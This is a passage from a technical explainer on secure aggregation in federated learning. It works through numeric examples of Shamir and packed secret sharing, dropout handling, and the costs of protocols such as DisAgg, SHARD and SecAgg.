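| Sum | 0.15 | 15 | 15 + 4043x | 4058 | 8101 | 2137 |

Servers 1 and 2 have the coefficients 2 and −1, so they recover 2 × 4058 − 8101 = 15. This is below p/2 and decodes to 0.15, the correct sum.

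The field elements add up to 10,022, which is more than p, but this does no harm. Only the true sum, with its sign, has to fit between −p/2 and p/2. That is certain if

$$N \times (\text{largest scaled value}) < \frac{p}{2}$$

With a clipping limit of 0.5, the largest scaled value in the example is 50. Since p/2 is 5003.5, the field can hold the sum from at most 100 clients. If 101 clients each contributed 0.50, the scaled sum would be 5050, which decodes to −49.57 instead of 50.50. An overflowed sum looks like a valid one, so the designer has to rule out overflow in advance. In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, clients also compare the result with a short check value, and the comparison fails if the sum has overflowed.

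### Rounding error and field size

Rounding changes each scaled entry by at most one half, so at a scale of 100 each client's error is at most 0.005. The error of the sum can grow with the number of clients, but the error of the average never exceeds 0.005. It is usually smaller, because some clients round up and others round down. The errors don't cancel when the entries are tiny. At this scale, an entry of 0.003 becomes 0, and if every client has such an entry, the global update loses it.

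A finer scale solves this but needs a larger field. With a scale of 65,536, the rounding error is below 0.00001. For 1,000 clients and a clipping limit of 1, p must then be larger than 2 × 1,000 × 65,536, or about 131 million, which still fits in 32 bits. A larger field does not remove the error from clipping. If the limit is too low, clients with large updates lose part of their contribution.

Servers can also avoid fixed scales by adding secret-shared floating-point numbers, the format in which computers normally store decimals, as in *MPCFL* (Kaminaga, Awaysheh and colleagues, 2023). The result is as precise as the same calculation on unprotected data. However, floating-point numbers have different exponents, which the servers must align before adding, so they must exchange messages during the calculation. With scaled whole numbers, each server adds on its own. Kaminaga and colleagues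 name fixed-point numbers as a way to reduce the communication.

### Weighting clients by their data

The simplest average gives every client the same weight. In the example, dividing 0.15 by 3 gives 0.05. The dual-server protocol with linear tags uses this average. The server sends the clients the number of participants, and each client divides the decoded sum by that number.

Clients can keep their numbers of training examples private in a weighted average by using Bonawitz and colleagues' method, which shares each client's count as an extra entry. If the three clients have 10, 40 and 50 examples, they share the weighted updates 250, −1600 and 1500, along with the counts. The servers recover the totals 150 and 100. Dividing 150 by 100 gives 1.5, which decodes to a weighted average of 0.015. The recipient learns that the clients have 100 examples in total, but not how many each has.

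If the counts are public, the servers can do the weighting instead. Public counts may reveal something sensitive, such as how many patients with a rare disease a hospital treats, but they let the servers cap a client's weight. With hidden counts and no further checks, a client could claim a million examples and dominate the average.

Weights also change the overflow condition, because the total number of training examples replaces N. In the example, 100 training examples times the largest scaled value of 50 is 5,000, which only just fits. With 1,000 clients that each have up to 10,000 training examples, a clipping limit of 1 and a scale of 65,536, p must exceed 1.3 trillion, which takes 41 bits, so 64-bit field elements are convenient.

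Kaminaga and colleagues weight each client by its number of examples divided by the total for all clients. These fractional weights suit their floating-point arithmetic, whereas protocols that use scaled whole numbers divide only at the end.

### Missing shares and failed servers

A client may lose its connection after sending shares to servers 1 and 2 but before reaching server 3, so the servers' totals include different clients. The simplest remedy is to leave out every client whose shares have not reached all the servers. This wastes some clients' work, but any t servers can still recover the sum. The servers could instead count a client whose shares have reached only t of them, but then those t servers would all have to stay online until the end.

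Published protocols use several versions of the first rule:

- In the dual-server protocol with linear tags, one server sends the other a list of the clients it has heard from. The second server can compute its own shares from keys it already holds, so each client has only one message that can get lost.
- Chandran, Önen and Schneider (2026), in *FLiPD*, have their two servers check that both shares of every client have arrived.
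- In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), a main server signs the list and sends it to several intermediate servers. Before adding anything, each of them checks the signature and makes sure that the list contains a minimum number of clients.

The servers should also release totals for only one list per round. If they released one sum with a client and another without it, subtracting one from the other would reveal that client's update.

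Once the clients have uploaded their shares, up to n − t servers can fail without affecting the result. If server 2 in the example crashes, servers 1 and 3 can still use their totals, 4058 and 2137. Their coefficients modulo 10007 are 5005 and 5003, and 5005 × 4058 + 5003 × 2137 leaves a remainder of 15, as before. The clients don't have to resend anything or stay online. If more than n − t servers fail, the round produces no result until enough of them return.

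This resilience weakens privacy. With three servers and a threshold of 2, any two operators can collude to read every update. A threshold of 3 prevents this, but then a single failure stops the round, as with additive sharing. Well-run servers can usually repeat the round after a failure.

### The cost of uploading shares

A model with a million parameters takes 4 MB to send as 32-bit numbers. With 64-bit field elements, each share vector takes 8 MB, so sending one to each of three servers takes 24 MB. This is six times as much because there are three servers and each number is twice as long. With five servers, the total would be 40 MB. Encryption adds very little to these totals.

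On a mobile connection that uploads 5 megabits per second, the time rises from about 6 seconds to 38. An institution with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection needs only 0.2 seconds. But for a model with a billion parameters, even the institution would need more than three minutes per round.

Bonawitz and colleagues wanted a protocol for phones that at most doubled the plain upload, because many phone users pay for their data. Sending shares to three servers would exceed this limit, tripling the upload even with 32-bit field elements. But the direct sharing they called "unworkable" requires even larger uploads, because users send shares of their whole vectors to other users. Phones drop out so often that each user would need many share-holders. With 100 of them, each user would have to send 800 MB to share a million parameters in 64-bit elements.

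They discussed designs with several servers separately and noted that such systems were already in use, but did not pursue that option because their own setting had a single service provider. Sun and colleagues raise a similar objection in their work on private model weights. They argue that real deployments have one permanent server, and that adding others that do not collude would change how these deployments work and require substantial extra infrastructure. This argument is good for a keyboard company with millions of users, but weaker for a group of hospitals, which are already separate organisations and may have suitable data centres.

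Kaminaga and colleagues describe such a case, in which several government departments want to detect fraudulent subsidy claims but may not pool their records. Each department trains a model on its own data and secret-shares the result among three servers. The participants can run these servers themselves or hire outside companies to do so. Kaminaga and colleagues built a prototype with Sharemind, a platform for computing on secret-shared data, and tested it with three clients on standard datasets. The prototype uses additive shares, so all three servers have to respond.

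| Dataset | Upload | Aggregation | Download |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4.6 s | 10.0 s | 4.8 s |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photos) | 10.1 s | 16.4 s | 5.5 s |
| CASA (daily activities) | 3.1 s | 6.8 s | 4.3 s |

Sharing, adding and returning the models takes between 14 and 32 seconds per round. Institutions that train for minutes or hours between rounds can easily accept this delay. However, the models were small, and the prototype's floating-point addition makes the aggregation step slower than simple addition modulo p would be.

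### Additive systems with short uploads

Most recent multi-server systems use additive shares instead of Shamir's scheme, and a good reason is the smaller upload. All additive shares but one are random numbers, so a client can choose a *seed*, a short random value from which a program generates a long vector of random-looking numbers. With two servers, the client sends the seed to one server, which generates its share vector from it, and sends the other server the update minus that vector. The upload is then barely longer than the plain update.

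Shamir's scheme with a threshold t below n saves less, because only t − 1 of the shares can be arbitrary. Those shares and the secret determine all the others, so at least two servers would still need full-length vectors. Using seeds also weakens the guarantee, because shares generated from a seed are safe only as long as nobody can distinguish the generator's output from random numbers.

The dual-server protocol with linear tags shrinks the download in the same way. The servers convert their totals into two vectors, and the client downloads one and generates the other from a key. Neither server sees the global model. Each client computes for 18 milliseconds on an update with 20,000 entries, which is about seven times faster than OPSA, an earlier protocol that relies on trusted hardware.

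Chandran and colleagues also use two servers and a seed, but they combine the update with the generated numbers by XOR instead of subtraction. With 100,000 parameters of 32 bits each, a client uploads 0.40 MB, the same as without protection. For the same number of parameters, a client uploads 0.80 MB in FLOD, an earlier two-server system, 51.6 MB in ELSA, and 59.1 MB in Prio. ELSA and Prio also let the servers check whether the clients' inputs are valid.

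The servers exchange far more data than the clients upload. For 100 clients, the traffic between servers is 7 GB per round, almost all of it from a filter that compares every pair of updates to find outliers. The aggregation takes only 0.19 GB. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients, so the filter's traffic would increase quickly in larger rounds. ScionFL, a related system, needs about an eighth as much traffic between servers but requires three servers, two of which must be honest.

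Clients can also shorten uploads by sending only the largest entries of each update, perhaps 0.3% of them. But the positions of these entries differ between clients and can reveal information about a client's data. Xu, Zheng and Hua (2025), in *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning*, hide both the values and the positions using three servers. Each client encodes the positions as a reordering of the vector and secret-shares this reordering in compressed form. The servers then jointly move the entries to their positions without learning what those positions are. This method uses secret sharing but not Shamir's polynomials.

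Xu and colleagues compared their system with a general-purpose method for hiding which parts of memory a computation uses. They added 100 vectors with 100,000 entries each, of which 1% were non-zero. Their servers exchanged up to 1,602 times less data and did up to 12,041 times less computation, and clients sent about a third less data. The general-purpose method is known to be very slow, so these factors are weak evidence of how the system compares with plain secure aggregation. Protecting against a malicious server multiplied the traffic between servers by about 2.67 and their running time by up to 3.67.

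Additional servers can also help when the sum needs random noise to hide individual records. If each of 100 clients adds its own noise, the noise in the sum is typically ten times as large as one client's contribution. In Gu et al.'s system, two servers add the noise to the secret-shared sum instead, so the total noise is only about 1.4 times as large as one server's contribution. Chandran et al. and Xu et al. also let the servers generate the noise.

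*Setup Once, Secure Always* also uses additive shares, but with more than two servers. Each intermediate server adds its shares and sends the total to the main server, which adds these totals to its own. In *Janus*, Pu, Gu and colleagues (2025) propose another two-server design, intended for training over many rounds as clients join and leave.

### Where Shamir shares remain

Recent systems use Shamir's scheme mainly when the share-holders are unreliable. For example, Mehmood et al. and Sun et al. give the shares to groups of clients, some of which may drop out.

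*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) uses Shamir shares with several servers, called aggregators, but each client shares only a short secret vector, not its update. The work to create the shares is proportional to the length of this vector times the number of aggregators and does not depend on model size. Clients also commit to the coefficients of their polynomials, which makes it harder to send inconsistent shares. They send their updates separately from the shares, and each aggregator combines the updates from its own group of clients before exchanging full-length vectors with the other aggregators.

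None of these multi-server systems uses the direct protocol, in which each client sends every server a full-length Shamir share of its update. That protocol is easy to understand and tolerates server failures, but designers have generally preferred shorter uploads, even if every server then has to respond.

### Several servers in production

The largest documented deployment, Divvi Up, adds up usage statistics, not model updates. It is run by the non-profit ISRG and uses the DAP protocol with two servers. According to *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026), it has processed more than 4.5 billion reports in over three years, with peaks above 450 million in a single week. One user is Mozilla, whose rules forbid collecting data that could reveal which websites people visit in Firefox. A device takes less than a millisecond to split a measurement into shares.

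The shares follow IETF's *VDAF* (2026), a draft standard in which each server receives one share and at least one server must be honest.

Jones and Geoghegan report that the hardest obstacle was finding an independent organisation to run the second server. A company cannot run both, because it could then combine the shares. ISRG therefore offers to run one server while the customer runs the other. A company that wanted to train a model this way would face the same problem, whatever sharing scheme it chose.

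*Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) proposes an architecture that would extend this approach to federated learning. It builds on Prio, with clients sending additive shares to two or more servers, and adds noise to protect individuals. The main difference from Divvi Up's current work is the amount of data. A usage report may contain a single count or a short histogram, so sending it twice adds very little traffic, whereas a model update can contain millions of entries.

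## Packed shares and committees of clients

In the direct protocol, every server receives a share as long as the whole update, so each extra share-holder adds a full-length upload. *Packed sharing* makes the shares shorter by hiding several entries of the update in one polynomial. This makes it practical for a client to share its update among hundreds of other clients, so the operator no longer has to find independent organisations to run extra servers.

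### Several secrets in one polynomial

Only one of the t coefficients of a Shamir polynomial carries data. In *Communication Complexity of Secure Computation*, Franklin and Yung (1992) generalised the scheme so that one polynomial carries k secrets, where k is called the *packing factor*.

Suppose that any c colluding share-holders must learn nothing. The owner of the secrets $s_1, \dots, s_k$ draws c random numbers $r_1, \dots, r_c$ and finds the polynomial $q$ of degree at most k + c − 1 that takes these k + c values at agreed points:

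$$q(\beta_1) = s_1, \dots, q(\beta_k) = s_k, \quad q(\beta_{k+1}) = r_1, \dots, q(\beta_{k+c}) = r_c \pmod p$$

Each share-holder receives the value of $q$ at its own point. That point must not be one of $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_k$, because the share would then be one of the secrets.

This form of packed sharing is called *Lagrange coding*, after the interpolation formula that produces the polynomial. Yu, Li and colleagues developed it in *Lagrange Coded Computing* (2018) for spreading a computation over many machines, some of which may be slow or curious. With k = 1 and the secret at 0, it is Shamir's scheme with threshold c + 1. Another form of packed sharing uses the secrets and the random numbers as the polynomial's coefficients.

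Any k + c shares determine the polynomial, and its values at $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_k$ are the secrets. Any c shares reveal nothing about the secrets because, as in Shamir's scheme, exactly one polynomial fits those shares together with any guess at the k secrets.

Shamir's scheme has a single threshold, but packing separates the privacy threshold, c, from the recovery threshold, k + c. A group of colluders larger than c but smaller than k + c learns something about the secrets but cannot recover them all. This gap is unavoidable when each share is only one number long, because the first c shares carry no information about the k secrets and each further share can add at most one number's worth. Recovering all the secrets therefore takes at least k + c shares. Yu and colleagues proved this bound for schemes whose shares are weighted sums of the secrets and random numbers.

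Packed shares are still additive. If all clients use the same points, the sum of their polynomials equals the sum of their first secrets at $\beta_1$, the sum of their second secrets at $\beta_2$, and so on. Each share-holder adds the shares it receives, and any k + c of these totals are enough to recover all k sums.

### A worked example with two entries per client

This example uses p = 97, k = 2 and c = 1, with four share-holders at the points 1 to 4. Each client makes a polynomial of degree at most 2 whose value at 0 is the first entry of its update and whose value at −1 is the second. The client draws the coefficient of x² at random, which has the same effect as drawing the polynomial's value at a third point. All numbers in the table are modulo 97.

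| | First entry | Second entry | Polynomial | Share 1 | Share 2 | Share 3 | Share 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 + 7x + 10x² | 22 | 59 | 19 | 96 |
| Client 2 | 12 | 3 | 12 + 39x + 30x² | 81 | 16 | 11 | 66 |
| Sum | 17 | 11 | 17 + 46x + 40x² | 6 | 75 | 30 | 65 |

Suppose share-holder 4 drops out. The other three have interpolation coefficients 3, −3 and 1 at the point 0, which give 3 × 6 − 3 × 75 + 30 = −177, or 17 modulo 97. Their coefficients at the point −1 are 6, −8 and 3, which give 6 × 6 − 8 × 75 + 3 × 30 = −474, or 11 modulo 97. Each share-holder handles one number per client instead of two.

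One share-holder alone learns nothing about client 1's entries. If share-holders 1 and 2 pool their shares, 22 and 59, they can work out that the second entry is three times the first, minus 7. That leaves 97 possible pairs of entries instead of 9,409. They still don't know either entry, but a correct guess of one would give them both.

### Trading privacy for shorter shares

With n share-holders, of which d may drop out, the scheme works as long as

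$$k + c + d \le n$$

With a larger packing factor, the protocol therefore tolerates fewer colluders or fewer dropouts. The table shows the options for 100 share-holders, 20 of which may drop out, and an update with a million 64-bit entries.

| Packing factor | Colluders who learn nothing | Total upload per client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 800 MB |
| 20 | 60 | 40 MB |
| 50 | 30 | 16 MB |
| 70 | 10 | 11 MB |

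The first increases in k save the most. Raising k from 50 to 70 saves less than 5 MB but cuts the number of tolerated colluders from 30 to 10. Yu and colleagues point out that packing also divides by k the number of random numbers a client draws and the number of additions a share-holder performs.

### FastSecAgg: every client holds shares

Kadhe, Rajaraman and colleagues (2020), in *FastSecAgg*, made every client in a round a share-holder for all the others. Their protocol has three steps.

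1. Clients exchange public encryption keys through the server.
2. Each client splits its update into packed shares and encrypts each share for its recipient. The server passes the encrypted shares on.
3. Each client adds the shares it has received and sends the total to the server, which recovers the sum.

A client that disappears after the second step still counts in the sum, because the others already hold its shares.

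The packing factor grows with the number of clients, N. If it is N/5, the N shares together are five times as long as the update, for any N. With ordinary Shamir shares, they would be N times as long.

Interpolating a polynomial through thousands of points takes a lot of computation, so Kadhe and colleagues replaced that step too. In their sharing scheme, FastShare, a client lists the secrets, random numbers and some zeros, then turns the list into shares with a fast Fourier transform, an efficient way of evaluating a polynomial at many special points. The zeros are placed so that the shares have simple relations to each other. In an example with 30 shares arranged in a grid, every row and column adds up to zero. The server can calculate a missing share if it is the only one missing from its row or column. Filling that gap may leave another row or column with only one missing share, which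 the server can then calculate.

FastShare's faster arithmetic makes it much less tolerant of dropouts. In one example with 1,000 clients, each polynomial hides 200 entries, any 100 colluding clients learn nothing, and 95 clients can drop out. Ordinary packed sharing with the same 200 entries and 100 random numbers can recover the entries from any 300 shares, so 700 clients could drop out. FastShare's tolerance also holds only for random dropouts, and only with high probability. Kadhe and colleagues argue that this is enough, because attackers choose which clients to corrupt, while dropouts have natural causes such as lost connections. If too many clients drop out, the round fails but no update leaks.

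Kadhe and colleagues compare how resource use grows, not measured running times. For N clients and updates of length L, the server's work in their protocol grows in proportion to L log N, compared with LN² in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol. Kadhe and colleagues acknowledge that SecAgg+, an improved version of the Bonawitz protocol, sends less data than theirs in absolute terms.

### SHARD: small groups in very large federations

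With millions of clients, no client can send a share to every other client. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (Stevens, Near and Skalka, 2022) divides the clients into small groups that each compute their own sum. But a sum over a small group reveals much more about its members than a sum over all clients, so in the paper's protocol, SHARD, each client first splits its update into two additive shares, called shards. The clients sum their first shards in one set of groups and their second shards in another.

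Stevens and colleagues illustrate this with four clients that each hold one bit and add modulo 2.

| Client | Secret | First shard | Second shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the first shards, A and B form one group and C and D the other. Each group's sum is 1, so the total is 0 modulo 2. For the second shards, A and C form one group and B and D the other. Each group's sum is 0, so this total is also 0. Adding the two totals gives 0, the correct sum of the four secrets modulo 2. The server can compute the sum of A's and B's first shards, but not the sum of their secrets, because their second shards went into different groups.

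If A and B had been in the same group both times, the server could have added their two group totals and learned the sum of their secrets. Stevens and colleagues prove that no such partial sum leaks if shared groups link all the honest clients into one connected network. Their rule for assigning groups spreads the members of each first group across different second groups.

The members of each group hold packed shares of each other's shards. With 100 million clients holding 100 numbers each, where 5% of clients are corrupt and 5% drop out, each client has to communicate with only 350 others. The server computes for less than half a second and each client for less than a tenth of a second, not counting network delays. But Stevens and colleagues found that earlier protocols that hide updates with masks need less communication for vectors of 100,000 entries or more. SHARD therefore suits short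 statistics from huge populations better than updates to large models.

### DisAgg: one committee per round

In DisAgg, by Mehmood and colleagues, only a small committee of clients holds shares, and the server changes the committee's members from round to round.

1. The server invites randomly chosen clients and sends them the prime, the committee size and the two thresholds. It continues once N clients have replied with public encryption keys.
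2. The server picks A of these clients at random to form the committee. It sends their public keys to the other clients, along with the current model, and sends the other clients' keys to the committee.
3. Each client outside the committee trains the model and cuts its update of M entries into k pieces of length M/k. It adds c random pieces of the same length and uses Lagrange coding to turn the k + c pieces into A shares, each also of length M/k. It encrypts each share for one committee member and uploads them all to the server.
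4. The server forwards the encrypted shares. Each committee member decrypts the shares addressed to it, adds them and returns the total.
5. As soon as k + c totals have arrived, the server interpolates, reads off the k pieces of the summed update and joins them together.

Committee members contribute no updates of their own in that round. The other clients can go offline after uploading, and the server interpolates only once, on the totals.

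Mehmood and colleagues describe the scheme as information-theoretically secure, which means that unlimited computing power would not help an attacker. This is true for colluding committee members who have up to c shares of an update, but not for the server, which relays all the shares in encrypted form and could read every update if it could break the encryption.

The guarantee also assumes a curious server, which picks the committee at random. A malicious server could fill the committee with clients that collude with it. To prevent this, DisAgg needs a *random beacon*, a trusted public source of random numbers. The server and the clients take a common seed from it at the start, which determines who serves on the committees.

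### How large the committee must be

Even if only 10% of all clients are corrupt, a randomly chosen committee can contain a much higher proportion of them. The number of corrupt members and the number of members who stay online each follow a *hypergeometric distribution*, which describes random draws without replacement.

Let $X_c$ be the number of corrupt members and $X_s$ the number who stay online. Mehmood and colleagues set three conditions:

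- $\Pr(X_c \ge c) < 2^{-40}$, so that the colluders almost never have enough shares to learn anything
- $\Pr(X_s < k + c) < 2^{-40}$, so that the server almost always receives enough totals
- $c < k + c$, so that each polynomial hides at least one entry

The experiments use a limit of $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion, but the designer can choose other values. Mehmood and colleagues assume the worst case, in which only honest members drop out. The first condition is slightly stricter than necessary, since exactly c colluders would still learn nothing.

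A small example shows how the first two conditions conflict. Suppose that 10 of 100 clients are corrupt, 10 drop out, and the committee has five members, with k = 1 and c = 3. The chance of drawing three or more corrupt members is about 1 in 150. Recovery needs four totals, so it fails if two or more members drop out, which has a chance of about 1 in 13. Lowering c to 2 only swaps the two probabilities.

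A larger committee reduces both risks, because the proportions in a large sample stay closer to those in the whole population. Mehmood and colleagues therefore fix the packing factor and use a program to search for a committee size and thresholds that satisfy all three conditions. A higher packing factor requires a larger committee.

SHARD uses the same distribution, but all its groups have to be safe at once. With 100 million clients there are hundreds of thousands of groups, so each one must meet a much stricter limit. Sun and colleagues, whose system trains on secret-shared weights, also choose the committee size and the privacy threshold together, since a larger committee may contain more corrupt members. They then add one member for every dropout they want to tolerate. These additions aren't always enough when several committees work together, because the calculations match up members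 in corresponding positions. If different positions drop out in different committees, too few complete matches may remain, even though each committee has enough members on its own.

Mehmood and colleagues also consider a stricter rule for members who may misbehave, under which corrupt and dropped-out members together must make up less than a third of the committee. The probability of breaking this rule must again be below $2^{-40}$. This rule requires larger committees and makes DisAgg slower.

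### Speed compared with OPA

The main comparison is with *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024), which Mehmood and colleagues call the previous best protocol. *OPA* also uses a committee, but its members hold shares of short seeds instead of shares of the updates.

Mehmood and colleagues simulated a round with 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters on a single machine. They assumed 10% of the clients were corrupt and 10% dropped out. For each protocol they tried six packing factors and kept the fastest, which gave committees of 830 members for DisAgg and 461 for OPA. They measured computation times but estimated communication times from the amount of data, assuming 5G phones that upload 2 MB and download 20 MB per second. Times for clients and committee members are averages per device.

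| Stage | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 51.0 s | 14.0 s |
| Client communication | 6.9 s | 13.6 s |
| Committee communication | 1.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Client computation | 27.8 s | 6.2 s |
| Committee computation | 0.2 s | 18.8 s |
| Server computation | 211.2 s | 8.9 s |
| Total | 298.3 s | 65.3 s |

DisAgg is about 4.6 times faster overall, but 87% of the time saved is in server computation, which an operator could also speed up with more hardware. A committee member's computation time rises from a fraction of a second to almost 19 seconds. A phone would take longer, because the simulation ran on server processors.

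DisAgg's speed advantage over OPA also depends on packing. In Mehmood and colleagues' theoretical model, which covers up to a million clients and a million parameters, DisAgg is between 3.1 and 29.8 times faster than OPA when each protocol uses its best committee size. With the smallest possible committees, where each polynomial hides one entry, the ratio ranges from 0.03 to 2.15, so DisAgg can be more than 30 times slower.

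In training runs with real models, both protocols reached the same accuracy as unprotected training with the same rounding. With 297,000 trainable parameters of DistilBERT, a small language model, a round took 76 seconds with DisAgg, 74 without protection and 362 with OPA. The 2-second difference between DisAgg and no protection is too small to mean much, since the clients' computation happened to take 7 seconds less with DisAgg. With EfficientNet, an image model with 266,000 trainable parameters, a round took 193 seconds with DisAgg, 161 without protection and 468 with OPA.

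### What committee members have to download

Each committee member receives a share from every client, so its download is proportional to $NM/k$. With a million clients and a million parameters, the fastest configuration requires each member to download over 12 GB per round, which would take ten minutes at the assumed 5G speed. In the same setting, an OPA committee member downloads about 32 MB, because the length of its shares depends on the seed, not the model.

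The 12 GB figure assumes a committee of 1,607 and a packing factor of 1,331. That packing factor seems too high for the 20% dropout rate in the theoretical model. On average, only 1,286 members would stay online, fewer than the 1,331 needed for the packing alone. A lower packing factor would make the download larger. On the other hand, Mehmood and colleagues use 128-bit field elements, which they attribute to the security requirements of Shamir's scheme. The scheme's secrecy does not depend on the size of the prime, and the sum of a million 32-bit numbers fits in 52 bits. They suggest putting two parameters in each element, which would halve the download, but leave this to future work.

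A larger committee also reduces each member's download. For 10,000 clients and 10,000 parameters, Mehmood and colleagues report these options:

| Committee size | Packing factor | Download per member | Speed relative to OPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 100 | 16 MB | 3 times |
| 461 | 250 | 6.4 MB | 1.54 times |
| 551 | 305 | 5.2 MB | 1.18 times |

The DisAgg paper estimates that with a million clients and a million parameters, the download can fall to about 269 MB while DisAgg remains three times as fast as OPA. By the paper's formula, this takes a packing factor of about 59,000, so the committee would need more members than that, none of whom could contribute an update in that round.

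Slow connections can cancel out DisAgg's speed advantage over OPA. When 40% of the simulated clients had 4G and the rest 5G, DisAgg was still 10–30% faster. When 40% had 3G instead, it was 20–30% slower, because committee members took so long to download their shares. Mehmood and colleagues suggest treating 3G phones as dropouts. They tested this by training an image classifier for 30 rounds with 100 clients, 10 of them on 3G. Excluding those 10 made DisAgg faster than OPA but reduced the model's accuracy by about 1.5%.

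## Masked updates with secret-shared seeds

DisAgg's committee members must download so much data because every share contains a piece of an update. In the 2017 protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, usually called SecAgg, each client instead adds random-looking vectors, or *masks*, to its update and uploads the result once. Clients use Shamir's scheme to share only the short seeds and keys that generate the masks.

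### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose every pair of clients agrees on a random vector. One of the two adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If $s_{ij}$ is the vector that clients $i$ and $j$ agree on, with $i < j$, client $i$ uploads

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j > i} s_{ij} - \sum_{j < i} s_{ji} \pmod R$$

When the server adds all the uploads, each $s_{ij}$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the sum of the updates remains.

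In a small example, R = 100 and three clients hold the one-entry updates 5, 12 and 20. Clients 1 and 2 agree on the mask 61, clients 1 and 3 on 28, and clients 2 and 3 on 83.

| | Entry | Pairwise masks | Upload modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 5 | + 61 + 28 | 94 |
| Client 2 | 12 | − 61 + 83 | 34 |
| Client 3 | 20 | − 28 − 83 | 9 |
| Sum | 37 | 0 | 37 |

The uploads add up to 137, which is 37 modulo 100. The server cannot recover client 1's entry from 94, because every entry from 0 to 99 is consistent with some choice of masks.

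In this simple form, the method has two problems. Each mask is as long as the update, so agreeing on one with every other client would take as much communication as sending shares of the update directly. And if a client drops out before uploading, its masks no longer cancel.

### Agreeing on seeds

To avoid sending long masks, each pair of clients agrees on a seed and expands it into the same mask. They agree on the seed using *Diffie–Hellman key agreement*, which lets two parties compute a common secret by exchanging messages that anyone may read.

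In a toy version, the clients work modulo 97 with the public base 5. Client 1 keeps the secret exponent 3 and publishes 5³, which is 28 modulo 97. Client 2 keeps the secret exponent 4 and publishes 5⁴, which is 43. Client 1 then computes 43³ and client 2 computes 28⁴. Both get 64, because both powers equal 5¹² modulo 97. An eavesdropper who sees 28 and 43 can easily find the exponents here, but not with numbers of realistic size.

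Phones usually cannot contact each other directly, so the server relays the public keys. Each client publishes one key regardless of the number of other clients, and hashes each common secret into a seed.

### Recovering from a dropout

Suppose client 3's battery runs out before it uploads. The server has 94 and 34, which add up to 28 modulo 100, but the two entries add up to 17. The difference of 11 comes from the masks 28 and 83, which client 3 would have subtracted.

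The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for the seeds they have in common with client 3. But more clients may drop out before they answer, and the server must then remove their masks too. In the worst case, recovery takes as many rounds as there are clients. In an earlier masking protocol by Gergely Ács and Claude Castelluccia, each remaining client sent the server the sum of its leftover masks. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, this recovery step needed almost as much communication as the rest of the protocol, and it failed if anyone dropped out during it.

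To prepare for dropouts, each SecAgg client splits its secret Diffie–Hellman key into Shamir shares before masking anything and gives one share to every other client. If client 3 drops out, any t of the remaining clients can send the server their shares of its key. The server recovers the key, combines it with the public keys of clients 1 and 2 to compute both seeds, and regenerates the masks. Subtracting 28 + 83 from 28 gives −83, which is 17 modulo 100.

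### Late messages and the personal mask

A client that seems to have dropped out may only be slow. Suppose client 3's upload, 9, arrives just after the server has recovered its key. The server can now remove client 3's masks by computing 9 + 28 + 83 = 120, which is 20 modulo 100, client 3's private entry. A malicious server could do the same on purpose by claiming that client 3 had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore added a second mask, which this section calls the *personal mask*. Each client draws another random seed, which it has in common with nobody, expands it and adds the result to its upload. It also splits this seed into Shamir shares for the other clients. For every client, the server then has to choose which secret to recover:

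- If the client has uploaded, the server asks the others for shares of its personal seed.
- If the client has dropped out, the server asks for shares of its Diffie–Hellman key.

An honest client gives the server only one kind of share for each person, never both.

With personal masks of 40, 75 and 52, the three clients upload 34, 9 and 61. If client 3 drops out, the server adds 34 and 9 to get 43, then subtracts the personal masks of clients 1 and 2 (40 and 75) and the two leftover pairwise masks (28 and 83). The result is −183, which is again 17 modulo 100. If client 3's 61 arrives late, the server can remove only its pairwise masks, which gives 61 + 28 + 83 = 172, or 72 modulo 100. The personal mask of 52 still hides the entry, and the other clients will not reveal that mask's seed.

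The rule works only if all clients have the same list of dropouts, so the version for malicious servers adds a round in which the clients check that their lists match.

### One round of the protocol

Against a curious server, SecAgg has four steps.

1. Each client creates two Diffie–Hellman key pairs, one for the masks and one for encrypting shares. It sends the public keys to the server, which forwards them to everyone.
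2. Each client draws its personal seed and splits the seed and its secret mask key into shares. It encrypts one share of each for every other client and sends them through the server.
3. Each client computes a pairwise mask with everyone whose shares it has received, adds these masks and its personal mask to its update, and uploads the result.
4. The server tells the remaining clients who has uploaded. They reply with the shares it needs, and it removes the masks from the sum.

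The server needs at least t clients to respond at every step and otherwise abandons the round. A client that disappears before sending its shares can be left out without any correction, because no other client has made a mask with it. A client that disappears after uploading its masked update is still included in the sum, because the other clients can supply the shares of its personal seed.

### What the Shamir shares do here

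In SecAgg, the server adds masked updates and uses Shamir shares only to recover seeds and keys, one at a time. In a round with 500 clients, it recovers up to 500 separate secrets, each from its own set of shares. Unlike the direct protocol with several servers, SecAgg never adds shares together. It therefore doesn't need Shamir's additive homomorphism, and any other threshold scheme with the same secrecy would work.

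The server needs each seed separately. It could easily recover the sum of two seeds by adding their shares, but a standard pseudorandom generator does not turn that sum into the sum of the two masks.

The two kinds of arithmetic also use different moduli. The masked updates need a modulus R just large enough for the sum, perhaps 24 bits, and it need not be prime. The shares need a much larger field, because it has to be able to represent an entire secret key. Bonawitz and colleagues assume 256 bits per share in their cost estimates. A client sends each other client two shares, or 512 bits, regardless of the model's size.

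The same clients supply shares of every secret, so the server can compute the interpolation coefficients once and reuse them. This reduces the work of recovering the secrets from the order of N³ to N².

### Data and computing time

For 1,024 clients and updates of about a million 16-bit values, SecAgg needs 1.73 times as much data per client as sending the update in the clear. The cost formula that Bonawitz and colleagues give shows where the extra data come from:

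| | Data per client |
|---|---|
| Update in the clear, 16 bits per entry | 2.10 MB |
| Masked update, 26 bits per entry | 3.41 MB |
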